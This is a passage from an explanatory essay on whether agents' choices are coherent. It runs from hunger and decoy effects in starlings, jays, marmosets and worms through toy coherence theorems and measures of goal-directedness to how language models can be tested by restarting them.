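| 6 | Different | Equal | None detected (F = 0.2, p = 0.677) |

The second experiment also included trials with all three options, the two main rewards and a decoy. Among the birds whose intake differed, the researchers compared two-option trials from the low-intake treatment with three-option trials from the high-intake treatment. The birds chose the quicker reward a larger share of the time when the decoy was present, which violates regularity (p = 0.049). The ratio of choices between the two main rewards also changed, which violates the constant-ratio rule (p = 0.039). Comparing two-option trials from the high-intake treatment with three-option trials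 from the low-intake treatment showed no significant violation.

The researchers found no significant violations when the pair and triple trials came from the same treatment, so that the birds were equally well fed in both. They also found none in the six birds with equal intake. An experimenter who had tested pairs on a poor diet and triples on a rich one, without noticing the difference, could easily have reported that starlings are irrational.

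### How much can so few birds show?

The result from the ten birds is the most convincing, because only their food differed between treatments. The comparison between the two groups of six is weaker, because the researchers tested each group separately. One group gave p = 0.06 and the other p = 0.677, but a difference between two p-values doesn't show that the groups differed. Six birds are also too few to rule out a modest effect of the decoys.

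Another difficulty is that the extra feeding kept these six birds well fed at all times, because it raised intake in both treatments to the most that a bird could have earned with the slow decoy. In the other experiments, better-fed birds took longer to start pecking, and the researchers suggest that these birds may have paid less attention to the options. An inattentive bird might also ignore a decoy. Repeating the test with intake equally low in both treatments would help to settle whether this happened.

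The direction of the change is better evidence that hunger caused it. Schuck-Paim and colleagues chose decoys that should strongly affect choice if animals judge options by comparison. The slow decoy gave as much food as the larger reward but took twice as long, so it should have made the larger reward look good. The six birds with uncontrolled intake instead leaned towards the quicker reward, as expected from the hunger experiment. The difference between treatments also grew during each session as these birds ate (p = 0.006), but not in the birds with equal intake (p = 0.32).

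So hunger can make an animal's choices look irrational, though decoys may also have effects that this experiment was too small to detect. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that an animal's state explains every inconsistency reported in the literature.

Their procedure is useful well beyond starlings. They identified a state variable that might explain the inconsistency, held it equal to see whether the inconsistency disappeared, and then changed only that variable to see whether it came back. In the last step, hunger changed the preferences of ten birds that had never seen a decoy. This distinguishes their explanation from Herb's excuse about car shares, which only had to fit choices he had already made.

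### Hungry jays and bold jays

Without that last step, hunger can also become an excuse for inconsistent choices. In an earlier experiment by Thomas Waite, grey jays chose between one raisin a short way inside a tube and three raisins further in, where a bird might feel less safe. Jays that had previously chosen between two identical options were more willing to go for the three raisins than jays that had previously chosen between one raisin and three. Waite interpreted this as a bias. Schuck-Paim and colleagues noticed that the first group had collected only about 25 raisins beforehand and the second about 62, so the first group may have needed food more.

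Waite and others later tested the effect of stored food directly by enlarging jays' hoards. The birds became more willing to take the dangerous option, the opposite of what we would expect if hunger explained their choices. *State-dependent choice and ecological rationality* (Nevai, Waite and Passino, 2007) tried to explain this with an S-shaped relation between the size of a jay's hoard and its chances of surviving and breeding.

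Suppose a jay's chance of surviving the winter is 2% with 100 items stored, 10% with 200, 50% with 300, 90% with 400 and 98% with 500. For a jay with 100 items, the next 100 add 8 percentage points. If an experimenter gives it 100, the next 100 add 40 points, so it has more reason to take risks for food. For a jay that already has 300, the same gift reduces the value of the next 100 from 40 points to 8, so it has less reason to take risks.

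The model also assumes that jays make mistakes, and that they make fewer when the consequences are worse. Under quite general conditions, an animal that always chose perfectly should become more cautious as its supplies grow.

This explanation is possible, but Nevai and colleagues built it after seeing the result. Jays store tens of thousands of items, which would put them near the top of most such curves. The model explains the birds' boldness only if the useful part of the hoard is much smaller, perhaps because of theft and rot, or because a jay keeps track only of what it stored recently. If the observer can choose the shape of the curve and the bird's position on it, a larger hoard can explain either more caution or less. The model can still be tested, because it predicts that a large enough hoard should make the same birds cautious again.

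### Can a cycle be the best strategy?

Even an animal whose hunger is the same in every test may have good reason to choose in a cycle. Biologists judge a strategy by fitness, roughly the number of surviving descendants an animal can expect from it. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) shows that a strategy that maximises fitness can produce intransitive choices, because an option the animal turns down now may insure it against bad luck later.

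Suppose a bird has to feed itself today and tomorrow. Bush A supplies 3 units of food a day and bush B supplies 2. A swarm of insects, C, is available only today and offers an equal chance of 8 units or nothing. If the bird eats fewer than 3 units over the two days, it starves. With 3 to 5 units it will raise four chicks, with 6 to 9 it will raise five, and with 10 or more it will raise seven. Each time we test it, only two of the three sources are nearby.

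| Sources nearby | If it takes the first today | If it takes the second today | It picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A again tomorrow: 6 units, 5 chicks | A tomorrow: 5 units, 4 chicks | A |
| B and C | B again tomorrow: 4 units, 4 chicks | B tomorrow: 10 or 2 units, 3.5 chicks on average | B |
| C and A | A tomorrow: 11 or 3 units, 5.5 chicks on average | A again tomorrow: 6 units, 5 chicks | C |

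The bird picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, although it wants as many chicks as possible every time. It can risk gambling on the insects when bush A is nearby because A, unlike bush B, will keep it alive tomorrow if the gamble fails.

Giving the bird the same breakfast before each test wouldn't remove this cycle. The experimenter would have to equalise what the bird expects to be available the next day. If bush A were always available on the second day, the bird would average 5.5 chicks by choosing C on the first day, 5 by choosing A and 4 by choosing B, which ranks the three options without a cycle.

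Time can have a similar effect. University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* illustrates a later model by John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston with a developer who renovates one house at a time. The developer might prefer house B to house A if those were the only two. But the houses take different amounts of time to renovate, so A could be the better purchase if a third house were available.

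Such models show that an intransitive strategy can be a good one, but not that a real animal follows it for that reason. *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?* (2016) criticises an earlier model by the same three biologists on similar grounds. That model was meant to explain how natural selection could favour state-dependent valuation, in which an animal's state affects the value it gives to an option. The critics found that a simpler rule, based on limits to computation, did better in the model's own environment.

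### Equal food, different memories

Starlings can also prefer one of two identical rewards because of what they remember. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013) trained birds on two separate pairs of keys. Every key gave two pellets, after a delay of 5 or 10 seconds in the first pair and 10 or 20 seconds in the second. The researchers adjusted the pauses between trials so that both pairs supplied food at the same rate.

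The experimenters then let seven starlings choose between the two keys with a 10-second delay. The birds chose the better key of the second pair over the worse key of the first pair 69.7% of the time, although both gave the same food after the same wait. The birds' pecking suggested that they remembered both delays accurately, so they didn't seem to think one key was quicker.

Vasconcelos and colleagues could predict this preference from how quickly the birds pecked each key when it appeared alone. A simulation that always chose the faster response predicted 70.3%. The birds seem to have formed their preference during training instead of working it out by comparing the keys.

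Controlling hunger therefore isn't enough if the animal's memories also affect its choices. Experimenters can't reset a starling the way they can a language model, but they could train new birds on both 10-second keys in the same setting and see whether the preference disappears.

### Hunger made monkeys more consistent

Hunger can also affect how reliably an animal chooses what it prefers. Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, offered six marmosets every pair from a set of five foods. Each monkey saw each pair twice, with the sides swapped, under three feeding schedules. Yamada tested the monkeys an hour after their noon meal ("sated"), just before it ("non-sated"), and at noon after withholding their morning meal ("hungry").

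| Condition | Average share of triples that formed a cycle |
|---|---|
| Sated | 15.8% |
| Non-sated | 15.4% |
| Hungry | 5.4% |

A monkey choosing at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible combinations of three pairwise choices are cyclic. The sated monkeys produced fewer cycles than that, but about three times as many as the hungry ones (p = 0.039 for the difference between conditions).

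Changes in hunger from one test to the next can't easily explain these cycles, because within each condition the monkeys followed the same feeding schedule every day and made only two choices in a session. Their favourite foods also seemed to stay much the same across conditions, but a hungry monkey more consistently took the food it generally preferred. Yamada therefore attributes the cycles to noise in the monkeys' choices. A monkey with a coherent ranking could produce such cycles if it sometimes picked the wrong food or felt like trying something else.

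The starlings may have behaved in much the same way. They preferred the larger reward overall, and hunger made that preference stronger without reversing it. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that extra food matters less to a well-fed bird, so it loses less by choosing the poorer option. If so, the better-fed birds may still have considered the larger reward better.

The monkey data are limited, as Yamada acknowledges. Each pair came up only twice in each condition, so a modest change in a monkey's ranking could have gone unnoticed. Yamada counted 80 triples for each monkey in each condition, but these all came from the same 20 choices, so one odd choice could create several cycles. Still, the study suggests that an experimenter should equalise hunger at more than one level, because a test on hungry monkeys alone would have made them look almost perfectly transitive.

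### A cycle of smells

Cycles are harder to explain by hunger in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, tested genetically identical worms raised in the same conditions and kept without food for 45 to 60 minutes. They put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish with two attractive chemicals at the edges. A drug immobilised the worms when they reached a chemical, so each worm made only one choice and had no earlier choices to remember.

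The worms mostly chose in line with a ranking. Of 243 triples of different chemicals that the researchers could classify with confidence, only 3% formed a full cycle. But one cycle appeared reliably at particular doses, where the worms preferred trimethylthiazole (T) to isoamyl alcohol (I), I to diacetyl (D), and D to T.

These are majority preferences, so different worms might have had different rankings, like the pension savers. To check, the researchers retested the minority that had chosen T over D, and this time most of them chose D. If every worm prefers D to T, differences between worms can't explain the cycle. A worm with a coherent ranking that puts D above T can't hold both of the other preferences, T over I and I over D. The majorities for those two preferences would then have no worms in common, which is impossible if each contains more than half the population.

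Another possibility is that each worm has a coherent ranking at every moment but switches between rankings at random. A worm that chose T the first time would then probably choose D the second time, as the researchers found. Testing the minority again couldn't rule this out, but the researchers also investigated what happened inside the worms.

When Iwanir and colleagues filled the air with a moderate amount of D, worms that had been attracted to T moved away from it. Filling the air with T had no such effect on their attraction to D. The researchers traced the difference largely to a pair of sensory neurons called AWA, which respond to both chemicals. D weakened these neurons' response to T. Mutant worms without the AWA receptor for D were still attracted to T when D was in the air.

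Using the same procedure as the starling experiment, the researchers found a neuron in the worm that might explain the odd preference, disabled it, and saw the reversal disappear. The result also suggests that the smell of D makes T repellent, which would explain why the worms choose D over T without random changes in their rankings.

The same neurons may produce a decoy effect. When the worms could choose between I, D and plain buffer solution, about twice as many chose I as D. When T replaced the buffer, about twice as many chose D as I, although only about a tenth of the worms chose T. All the worms had gone without food beforehand, so a difference in feeding like the one that affected the starlings doesn't explain the reversal.

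An observer could still remove the cycle by treating "T with D in the air" as a different option from T alone, as Maurice distinguished two ways of staying at home. Unlike Herb's excuse, this distinction has a physical basis that a researcher can test. Whether the distinction makes the worm coherent depends on what the worm's preferences are about. If the worm cares about the smells themselves, T may really be worse when D is present. If it follows smells only to find food, the mixture may mislead it about where the food is.

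The worms' choices look coherent when the options are food rather than smells. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, offered individual worms two kinds of bacteria in varying amounts and measured how much of each they ate. The worms' choices satisfied GARP, the test economists apply to shoppers. But like the study of British smokers, this experiment involved only two goods, so it couldn't have found a three-way cycle like the one among the smells, in which no two choices conflict directly.

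## What can be tested when every state is known?

An observer can list every possible state of a small computer program, including the contents of its memory, and work out what the program would do in each. Nobody can do this for a starling or a worm. Since nothing inside the program can change without the observer knowing, if behaviour can ever prove an agent incoherent, it should be able to do so here.

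Wentworth and Lorell studied this case in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). Their agent moves through a fixed number of steps. Each action leads to one known next state, the policy may depend on the state and the time, and only the final state has any value.

### A robot with two charging bays

Suppose a warehouse robot begins the night at the left dock (L) or the right dock (R). It can drive from either dock to bay X or bay Y, where it stays until morning. Its policy is to go from L to X and from R to Y.

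Let v(X) and v(Y) be the values of ending the night in bay X and bay Y. The robot can reach both bays from L and picks X, so if that choice is optimal, v(X) is at least v(Y). From R it picks Y, so if that choice is also optimal, v(Y) is at least v(X). Both conditions hold only if the bays are equally good. So the policy is optimal only for a robot that doesn't care where it ends up, and for such a robot every policy is optimal.

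In a longer process, an observer works backwards from the end. A state is worth as much as the best final state the agent can still reach from it:

V(s, t) = the highest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ that the agent can move to from s.

When an optimal policy moves to one state but could have moved to another, the final state it will reach must be at least as good as the one it would have reached from the other state. If chains of these comparisons lead from every final state to every other, all the final states must have equal value, and the policy is optimal only for an agent that doesn't care how things end. Otherwise some unequal values fit. To find them, an observer can group final states that are connected by chains in both directions. The comparisons between groups then can't run in a circle, so the observer can number the groups from worst to best.

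The chains matter because a policy can fail without choosing differently between the same two options. In Wentworth's earlier post *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), an agent swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie, although it could keep what it has each time. The carrot must be at least as good as the cookie, the pizza as the carrot, and the cookie as the pizza, so all three are equally good. Under a stricter rule in the same post, an indifferent agent has to choose at random. An agent that always makes the same swap therefore can't be indifferent, and no values fit the cycle.

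If the program stores its values, an observer may not need the policy to test them for coherence. The same post describes a game in which a player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it, and only the last number earns points. The permitted operations lead from 23 to 22, 23, 25 or 70, so the value stored for 23 on turn 5 must equal the highest value stored for those four numbers on turn 6. If the program stores 40 for 23 on turn 5 and 55 for 70 on turn 6, its values are inconsistent, whichever final numbers earn points.

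The theorem involves no dealer or payments, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone would really use the robot as a money pump. It does require knowing what the robot would do from both docks, although the robot leaves from only one of them on any given night. An observer can find this out by restarting the program and running it again, which isn't possible with a traveller.

Agents can also fail this test without having circular preferences. The simplest example in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* is an agent that could move anywhere but always stays where it is. Wentworth's committee of two, choosing among A, B and A-minus, fails in a similar way because its preferences are incomplete and it turns down most swaps.

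The result still holds approximately when the robot makes small errors. If the robot may fall short of its best result by up to ε, its choices show that the values of the two bays differ by at most ε. Wentworth and Lorell warn that the proof fails if the agent can't see the whole state. Such an agent might do something only to learn where it is, or to leave itself a note for later.

### One bit of memory

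The robot's policy might be a sensible way to save electricity, if bay X is closer to the left dock and bay Y is closer to the right dock. But the theorem assigns no value to the journey, so the electricity used matters only if it affects the final state, such as the charge left in the battery.

Even a much smaller addition is enough. Suppose the robot has one bit of memory, which records the dock it started from. There are now four final states, and we can give them these values.

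| Start | Bay | Final state | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | X | X, with "L" in memory | 1 |
| L | Y | Y, with "L" in memory | 0 |
| R | X | X, with "R" in memory | 0 |
| R | Y | Y, with "R" in memory | 1 |

From either dock, the robot gets 1 by following its policy and 0 by departing from it. The policy is now optimal for values that aren't all equal, even though the robot drives exactly as before and never has to use the bit. A line in the warehouse logbook would have the same effect, provided the logbook is part of the final state.

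The robot has four possible policies. Only "always X" and "always Y" can be optimal for unequal values without the bit, but all four can be with it. If the robot's memory is wiped before morning and nothing else records where it started, the two routes to X end in the same state again, so the original argument holds.

### When the state records everything

The same trick works for any policy if the state records the agent's whole history. Suppose a process lasts T steps, and the state at each step is a complete record of what has happened so far. Give each final history h the value

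v(h) = −(the number of steps in h at which the agent departed from the policy).

Suppose the agent is at any point in the process, including one that the policy would never have reached, and the record already contains d departures. The agent can't remove them, so it can't score more than −d. If it follows the policy from then on, it adds none and scores exactly −d. The policy is therefore optimal from every possible history. The values are unequal whenever the agent has at least two actions available at some point, because it loses a point by taking the wrong one. The proof also works if chance affects what happens after each action, since chance can't add or remove a departure.

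This is close to Shah's construction, which gave a point for each act of obedience, except that all the value is now in the final state, as Wentworth and Lorell require. An observer can still explain any policy, because the final state may contain a record of everything before it.

How many policies fail the test depends on how much of the past the robot's state records. Suppose the robot always starts from the same dock and makes three moves, each to bay X or Y. If it remembers everything, it can face seven different histories at which it has to choose, so it has 2⁷ = 128 possible policies, all of which pass. If only its present bay and the time matter, it has five choices, one for the first move and two for each later move, so there are 2⁵ = 32 policies. Half of these fail because their last move depends on where the robot is. The earlier moves don't affect the result in this example, because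 the robot can reach either bay on its last move.

The test works only if different routes merge into outcomes that the agent values alike. A comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* points out that every language model therefore counts as coherent if the state is the text so far and each action adds a piece of text to the end. There is then only one route to any given text, so routes never merge.

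### Utility over what?

Wentworth and Lorell accept that an observer can describe anything as maximising some utility function, but they take coherence to be about "utility over some specific stuff", usually things far away in time. They compare this to an electric field. Freely placed charges can produce any field, but only some fields are possible where there are no charges. Similarly, an agent's policy is constrained while nothing it does has value in itself. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* adds that short-term goals can explain even a rock's behaviour.

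Some readers of the theorem replied that the result depends mostly on the choice of "stuff". The last section supports them. An agent's refusal to tell lies can be described as a preference about its own conduct or, if someone keeps a permanent archive, as a preference that the archive contain no lies in fifty years' time. The second description concerns a distant final state, but it rules out no more behaviour than the first.

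A tester has good reason to treat two states as the same outcome when no agent could predict or detect the difference between them, because an agent can't aim at such a difference. For example, the exact positions of all the air molecules in fifty years may depend on every lie told today, so that no two histories ever merge. The tester can still ignore that difference. This doesn't settle the case of the robot's memory bit, because the robot can read it. The tester has to decide whether the bit is worth caring about, as Broome did with Maurice's cowardice, or find out whether the robot cares about it.

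He might do so by changing the bit. Suppose the robot starts at L and drives to X, and the tester then changes its memory to "R" and offers it a free move. A robot with the values in the table would go to Y. If it stays at X, those values were wrong. An observer could still propose new values that fit what it did, but he would have to abandon his original ones.

### How easily could the policy have arisen by chance?

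A verdict that one spare bit can reverse isn't very informative, and several researchers have looked for a measure of degree instead. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, built on a project that Dylan Xu had begun with Ngo as his mentor. They compare two ways of producing a policy. One is to draw a reward function at random and then pick a policy that is optimal, or nearly optimal, for it. The other is to pick an action at random for each state. Their measure of a policy π is

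G(π) = P(π | random rewards) ÷ P(π | random actions).

A policy scores highly if it is optimal for many different reward functions. A score of 1 means the policy is no more likely to come from pursuing a reward than from choosing at random.

As a small example, suppose the robot's reward for each final state is drawn independently from the range −1 to 1. Without memory, X has the higher reward half the time, so "always X" has probability 1/2 under random rewards, compared with 1/4 under random actions, since there are four policies. With the memory bit, there are four final states with separate rewards, and each of the four policies is best a quarter of the time.

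| Policy | G without memory | G with the memory bit |
|---|---|---|
| Always X | 2 | 1 |
| Always Y | 2 | 1 |
| L to X, R to Y | 0 | 1 |
| L to Y, R to X | 0 | 1 |

With the bit, every policy passes the theorem's test. G improves on this by giving every policy the same middling score, which shows the tester that he can no longer tell them apart.

The results in the table depend on attaching rewards to final states. Xu and Rivera's main definition instead gives each transition between states its own reward. Driving from L to X and driving from R to X would then have unrelated rewards, and all four policies would score 1 even without memory. In a longer process, transition rewards can still distinguish between policies, because two routes that meet share all later rewards.

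Nobody can work through every reward function in a large environment, so Xu and Rivera estimate G with a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into two kinds. They generate equal numbers of policies in each of the two ways and train the classifier to tell them apart. If it gives probability p that a policy came from random rewards, Bayes' theorem implies that

G = p ÷ (1 − p).

For "always X" without memory, an ideal classifier would give p = 2/3, and so G = 2.

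They also use a version with sparse rewards, in which only some transitions or states have a reward that isn't close to zero. A sparse reward function is simpler to specify than one that lists a reward for every transition or state, so it leaves less room for the convoluted goals that can explain any policy. Doing well under sparse rewards also requires looking further ahead.

### What did the classifiers learn?

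Xu and Rivera first tried this on 10,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and four actions. Every state had an action that left the agent where it was. They solved half the environments for sparse rewards and gave the other half random policies. The feature that best predicted the type of policy was whether the agent got stuck in a state by choosing to stay there. The next best was how many other states it could reach directly from those it visited. Policies that pursued rewards tended to stay put less and have more states within direct reach. Combining features raised accuracy by only one to four percentage points, and a small neural network did little better than logistic regression, a much simpler method.

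The method worked less well in environments without this structure. When transitions were random, Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions for the same environment and found that the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times. Optimal policies were then almost as varied as random ones, so a classifier had little to learn.

Xu and Rivera next used Taxi, a standard test environment in which a driver has to collect a passenger and deliver them to the right place. It has 500 states and six actions. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, and an ensemble of 40 neural networks learned to distinguish the two groups. The networks could have done this without learning to recognise coherence, so Xu and Rivera tested them on other kinds of policies.

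In the most revealing check, which used Wentworth's definition, Xu and Rivera took policies trained to drive the taxi properly and changed 70 to 80 actions in each. The taxi then went round in loops, and the policies weren't optimal for any values of the final state. The classifiers gave the damaged policies roughly the same scores as before. Xu and Rivera then swapped the actions in pairs throughout, so that the taxi drove north where it had driven south and east where it had driven west. The scores still didn't change. Policies that stayed in one place before the swap generally still did afterwards, and Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were probably responding to something like how often a policy stays put.

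This is a serious failure for a test of coherence, though it doesn't count against the formula for G. An exact calculation gives 0 for a robot that goes from L to X and from R to Y, as the table shows. The classifiers had found an easier way to separate their training examples. Xu and Rivera also question whether Wentworth's definition suits Taxi, where the driver loses a point with each step. They found that the longer a policy trained, the less well its stored values fit the equation for V, which assumes that nothing before the end has any value.

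In a similar test on a language model, copies of Llama 2 7B were fine-tuned with feedback on either every piece of text in a passage or one piece chosen at random. A classifier that examined the model's internal activity could often identify which kind of feedback a copy had received. This is evidence about how the model was trained, and connecting it with having goals would take a further argument.

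### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how much a given utility function helps to predict an agent's behaviour. The measure draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting its behaviour.

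An agent may be pursuing a goal badly, so MEG considers every level of competence. For each level of success, it takes the policy that achieves that much utility but is otherwise as random as possible. With a single decision, these policies have the form

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × expected utility of that action),

where β measures competence. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more and more reliably. MEG finds the β that best predicts the agent's actions and compares its predictions with random guessing:

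MEG = average of [log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1 ÷ number of actions)].

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose cheese is worth 1, no cheese is worth −1, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction sets β to log 2, which gives the correct action a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + 1/2) = 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 1/2 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because under this measure reliably failing at a goal is evidence of being directed at it.

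If the observer doesn't know the goal, he can take the highest score over a class of utility functions. Suppose the warehouse robot starts equally often at each dock and goes from L to X and from R to Y. If utility depends only on the bay, any prediction gives X the same probability from both docks. The best such prediction is 1/2, so the robot scores 0. If utility can also depend on the memory bit, every move can be predicted from some utility function, and the robot scores 0.69. Each of its other three policies would also score 0.69. All four policies are therefore as goal-directed as possible according to MEG, although they all look average according to G.

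MEG also depends on how often each situation comes up. If the robot starts at L nine nights in ten, the best prediction based on the bay alone gives X a probability of 0.9, and the robot's score rises from 0 to 0.37. Its policy is the same, but it now looks like an agent that wants to be in bay X and occasionally makes a mistake. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if an early difference leads them into different parts of the environment.

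They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which an agent has to reach a corner without the wind blowing it off a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, its score fell towards zero. They then kept the agent optimal but made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. Its score for the official goal fell, because an easy success is weaker evidence that an agent is trying. But when they searched a wide class of utility functions for the one that best explained the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed towards those squares.

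If utility can depend on the agent's own actions, any deterministic policy can be given the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over a set of variables that excludes the actions, such as the squares of a grid. They add that measuring a language model's goals in terms of the text it writes wouldn't tell us much. A set that is too small may leave out what the agent is pursuing, so they treat the score as evidence from one set of variables only. A low score therefore doesn't show that the agent has no goal.

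Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat it now or claim it for later. Each description makes different predictions in some environment, and there is always a more detailed one. This seems right, but experiments can still eliminate descriptions that someone has proposed, even if they can't find the one true description of the mouse's goal. For example, someone can replace the cheese with a different piece and see whether the mouse still goes there.

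### Wanting the wrong thing or choosing badly

The test in the toy theorem is whether a policy is optimal for at least one set of unequal values. A robot may fail this test because it has no such values, or because it has them but makes mistakes. For example, it may always want to reach bay X but get lost whenever it starts at R.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't determine an agent's preferences, even if the observer knows the environment completely and knows what the agent would do in every state. The observer has to split the agent's policy π into a reward function R and a planning algorithm (planner) p, as with the traveller who may love round trips or hate them. A pair fits the policy if p(R) = π.

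Every possible reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy π, because a planner can produce π whatever the reward is. The observer therefore can't rule out any reward function without assuming something about the planner. Here are five explanations of why the robot goes from L to X and from R to Y.

| What it wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing | It follows a fixed list of instructions |
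| To take exactly the actions it takes | It picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly those actions | It picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| To reach bay X | It plans well from L and gets lost from R |
| To reach bay Y | It plans well from R and gets lost from L |

All five make the same prediction for both docks. An observer who assumes that the agent is always optimal can often narrow down its goal by testing it in many environments. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this stops working once the observer allows for mistakes by the agent, since each new choice may be a new mistake.

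Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the first three in the table, which are empty but among the simplest available. A pair counts as simpler if a shorter computer program can produce it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The first three explanations need little more than that, because a programmer who has the policy can write "want nothing and do this" in a few extra lines.

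Simplicity also does not distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing both the preferences and the rule for choosing, as with the traveller who hates round trips and always picks what she likes least, gives another pair that fits the behaviour, and its program is only a few lines longer.

Program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation of human behaviour takes a single character, and the result would be false for that language. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by considering only languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, take little space. This restriction is fair because building a language around the right answer would mean assuming what the observer was trying to find out.

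They also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complicated than the empty ones, because it would have to describe every human bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture, supported mostly by the fact that people disagree about what is rational and nobody has yet found a simple theory. The proof that simplicity can't separate a goal from its opposite doesn't depend on this conjecture.

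The consequences could be serious for a machine that tries to help someone by inferring what they want. Applying an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour. To avoid this, the machine needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

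A tester might assume that the robot makes fewer mistakes when it has a better map. If the robot switches from R to X once it has a better map, he can conclude that it wanted X and had been getting lost. That conclusion depends on the assumption, since a better map might also have changed what the robot wanted.

### Adding information from outside the behaviour

Later researchers have mostly looked for ways to supply the missing assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes observing agents on tasks where their rewards are known, and training a model to infer rewards from behaviour. The model can then learn what mistakes look like without anyone describing them. This should work as long as agents make similar mistakes on tasks where their rewards are unknown.

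*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for incompetence by measuring an agent's abilities separately. It then compares the agent's performance with the best it could achieve by using those abilities fully. An agent scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow and 0 if it does no better than random choice. A robot with a poor sense of direction could still score highly for trying to reach bay X.

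The word "coherent" also has other meanings. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) defines it relative to a rule for how strongly future rewards should influence each step, and a policy that is coherent in this sense doesn't necessarily obtain the highest reward. Readers therefore have to check which definition a writer is using.

Much of this work assumes that the agent stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier attempts to improve reward inference by modelling people's mistakes all assumed that the person's policy was fixed over time. But a learner's early choices may be poor evidence of what she wants, because she hasn't yet discovered how to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention in a footnote that we can turn a policy that depends on the past into a fixed one by including the whole history in the state. This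 is mathematically convenient, but it also lets every policy pass the coherence test, because two different histories never lead to the same state.

Knowing how an agent behaves in one environment also lets us predict its behaviour in another only within limits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how an agent might act in a new setting, assuming that an internal model of the world guides it. The observer sees the agent's actions and has to allow for every internal model that could have produced them.

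One way to reduce this uncertainty is to look inside the agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to find its way to a goal square in grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The model could see the whole grid at every step, so it didn't need to remember anything.

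They first checked whether the model treated equivalent problems alike. They reflected and rotated the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, and found no significant change in its performance, which supports treating those versions as the same task. A key that opened nothing had more effect. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs in grids with such a key, and 75% of its wasted moves there were towards the key. An observer who saw only those moves might conclude that the model wanted the key, but it might also have been making a mistake, since keys in other grids did open doors.

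Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small programs for reading information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with approximate positions for the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. If a robot that starts at R has an internal map that places it at L, its trip to the wrong bay looks like a mistake about where it is rather than a change in what it wants. But the probes show only what the model represents, and a model can represent a goal square accurately without preferring to be there. Rajcic and Søgaard's problem also applies here, because whoever trains the probe must first decide how finely to describe the goal.

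## How can language models be tested when their context changes?

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed while it answers, and nothing carries over from other conversations unless someone includes them in the text. A tester who runs the same weights on the same text therefore gets the same probabilities, apart from tiny differences in computer arithmetic. This lets the tester return a model to an earlier state. Experimenters couldn't do this with starlings, because they could feed the birds equally but couldn't erase what they had learned. Ngo's traveller couldn't get back to where she had been either, once she had left F.

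### What a restart rules out

Suppose a tester asks a model three questions, each in a new conversation, and it picks a kayak over a horse, a horse over a parrot and a parrot over a kayak. The traveller could explain these choices by saying that she made each one at a different time and with different memories. This can't explain the model's choices, because the time between conversations doesn't change the model, and none of the three runs has access to the other questions. The model can't have grown tired of boats, remembered refusing a horse or prepared for a later trade.

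The tester can also put a model in situations that would otherwise never arise. An observer at the stamp shop saw the collector choose in three states and had to guess what she would do at (B, 0), where she holds stamp B and has paid nothing. The tester can write a conversation that puts the model in that state and see what it does.

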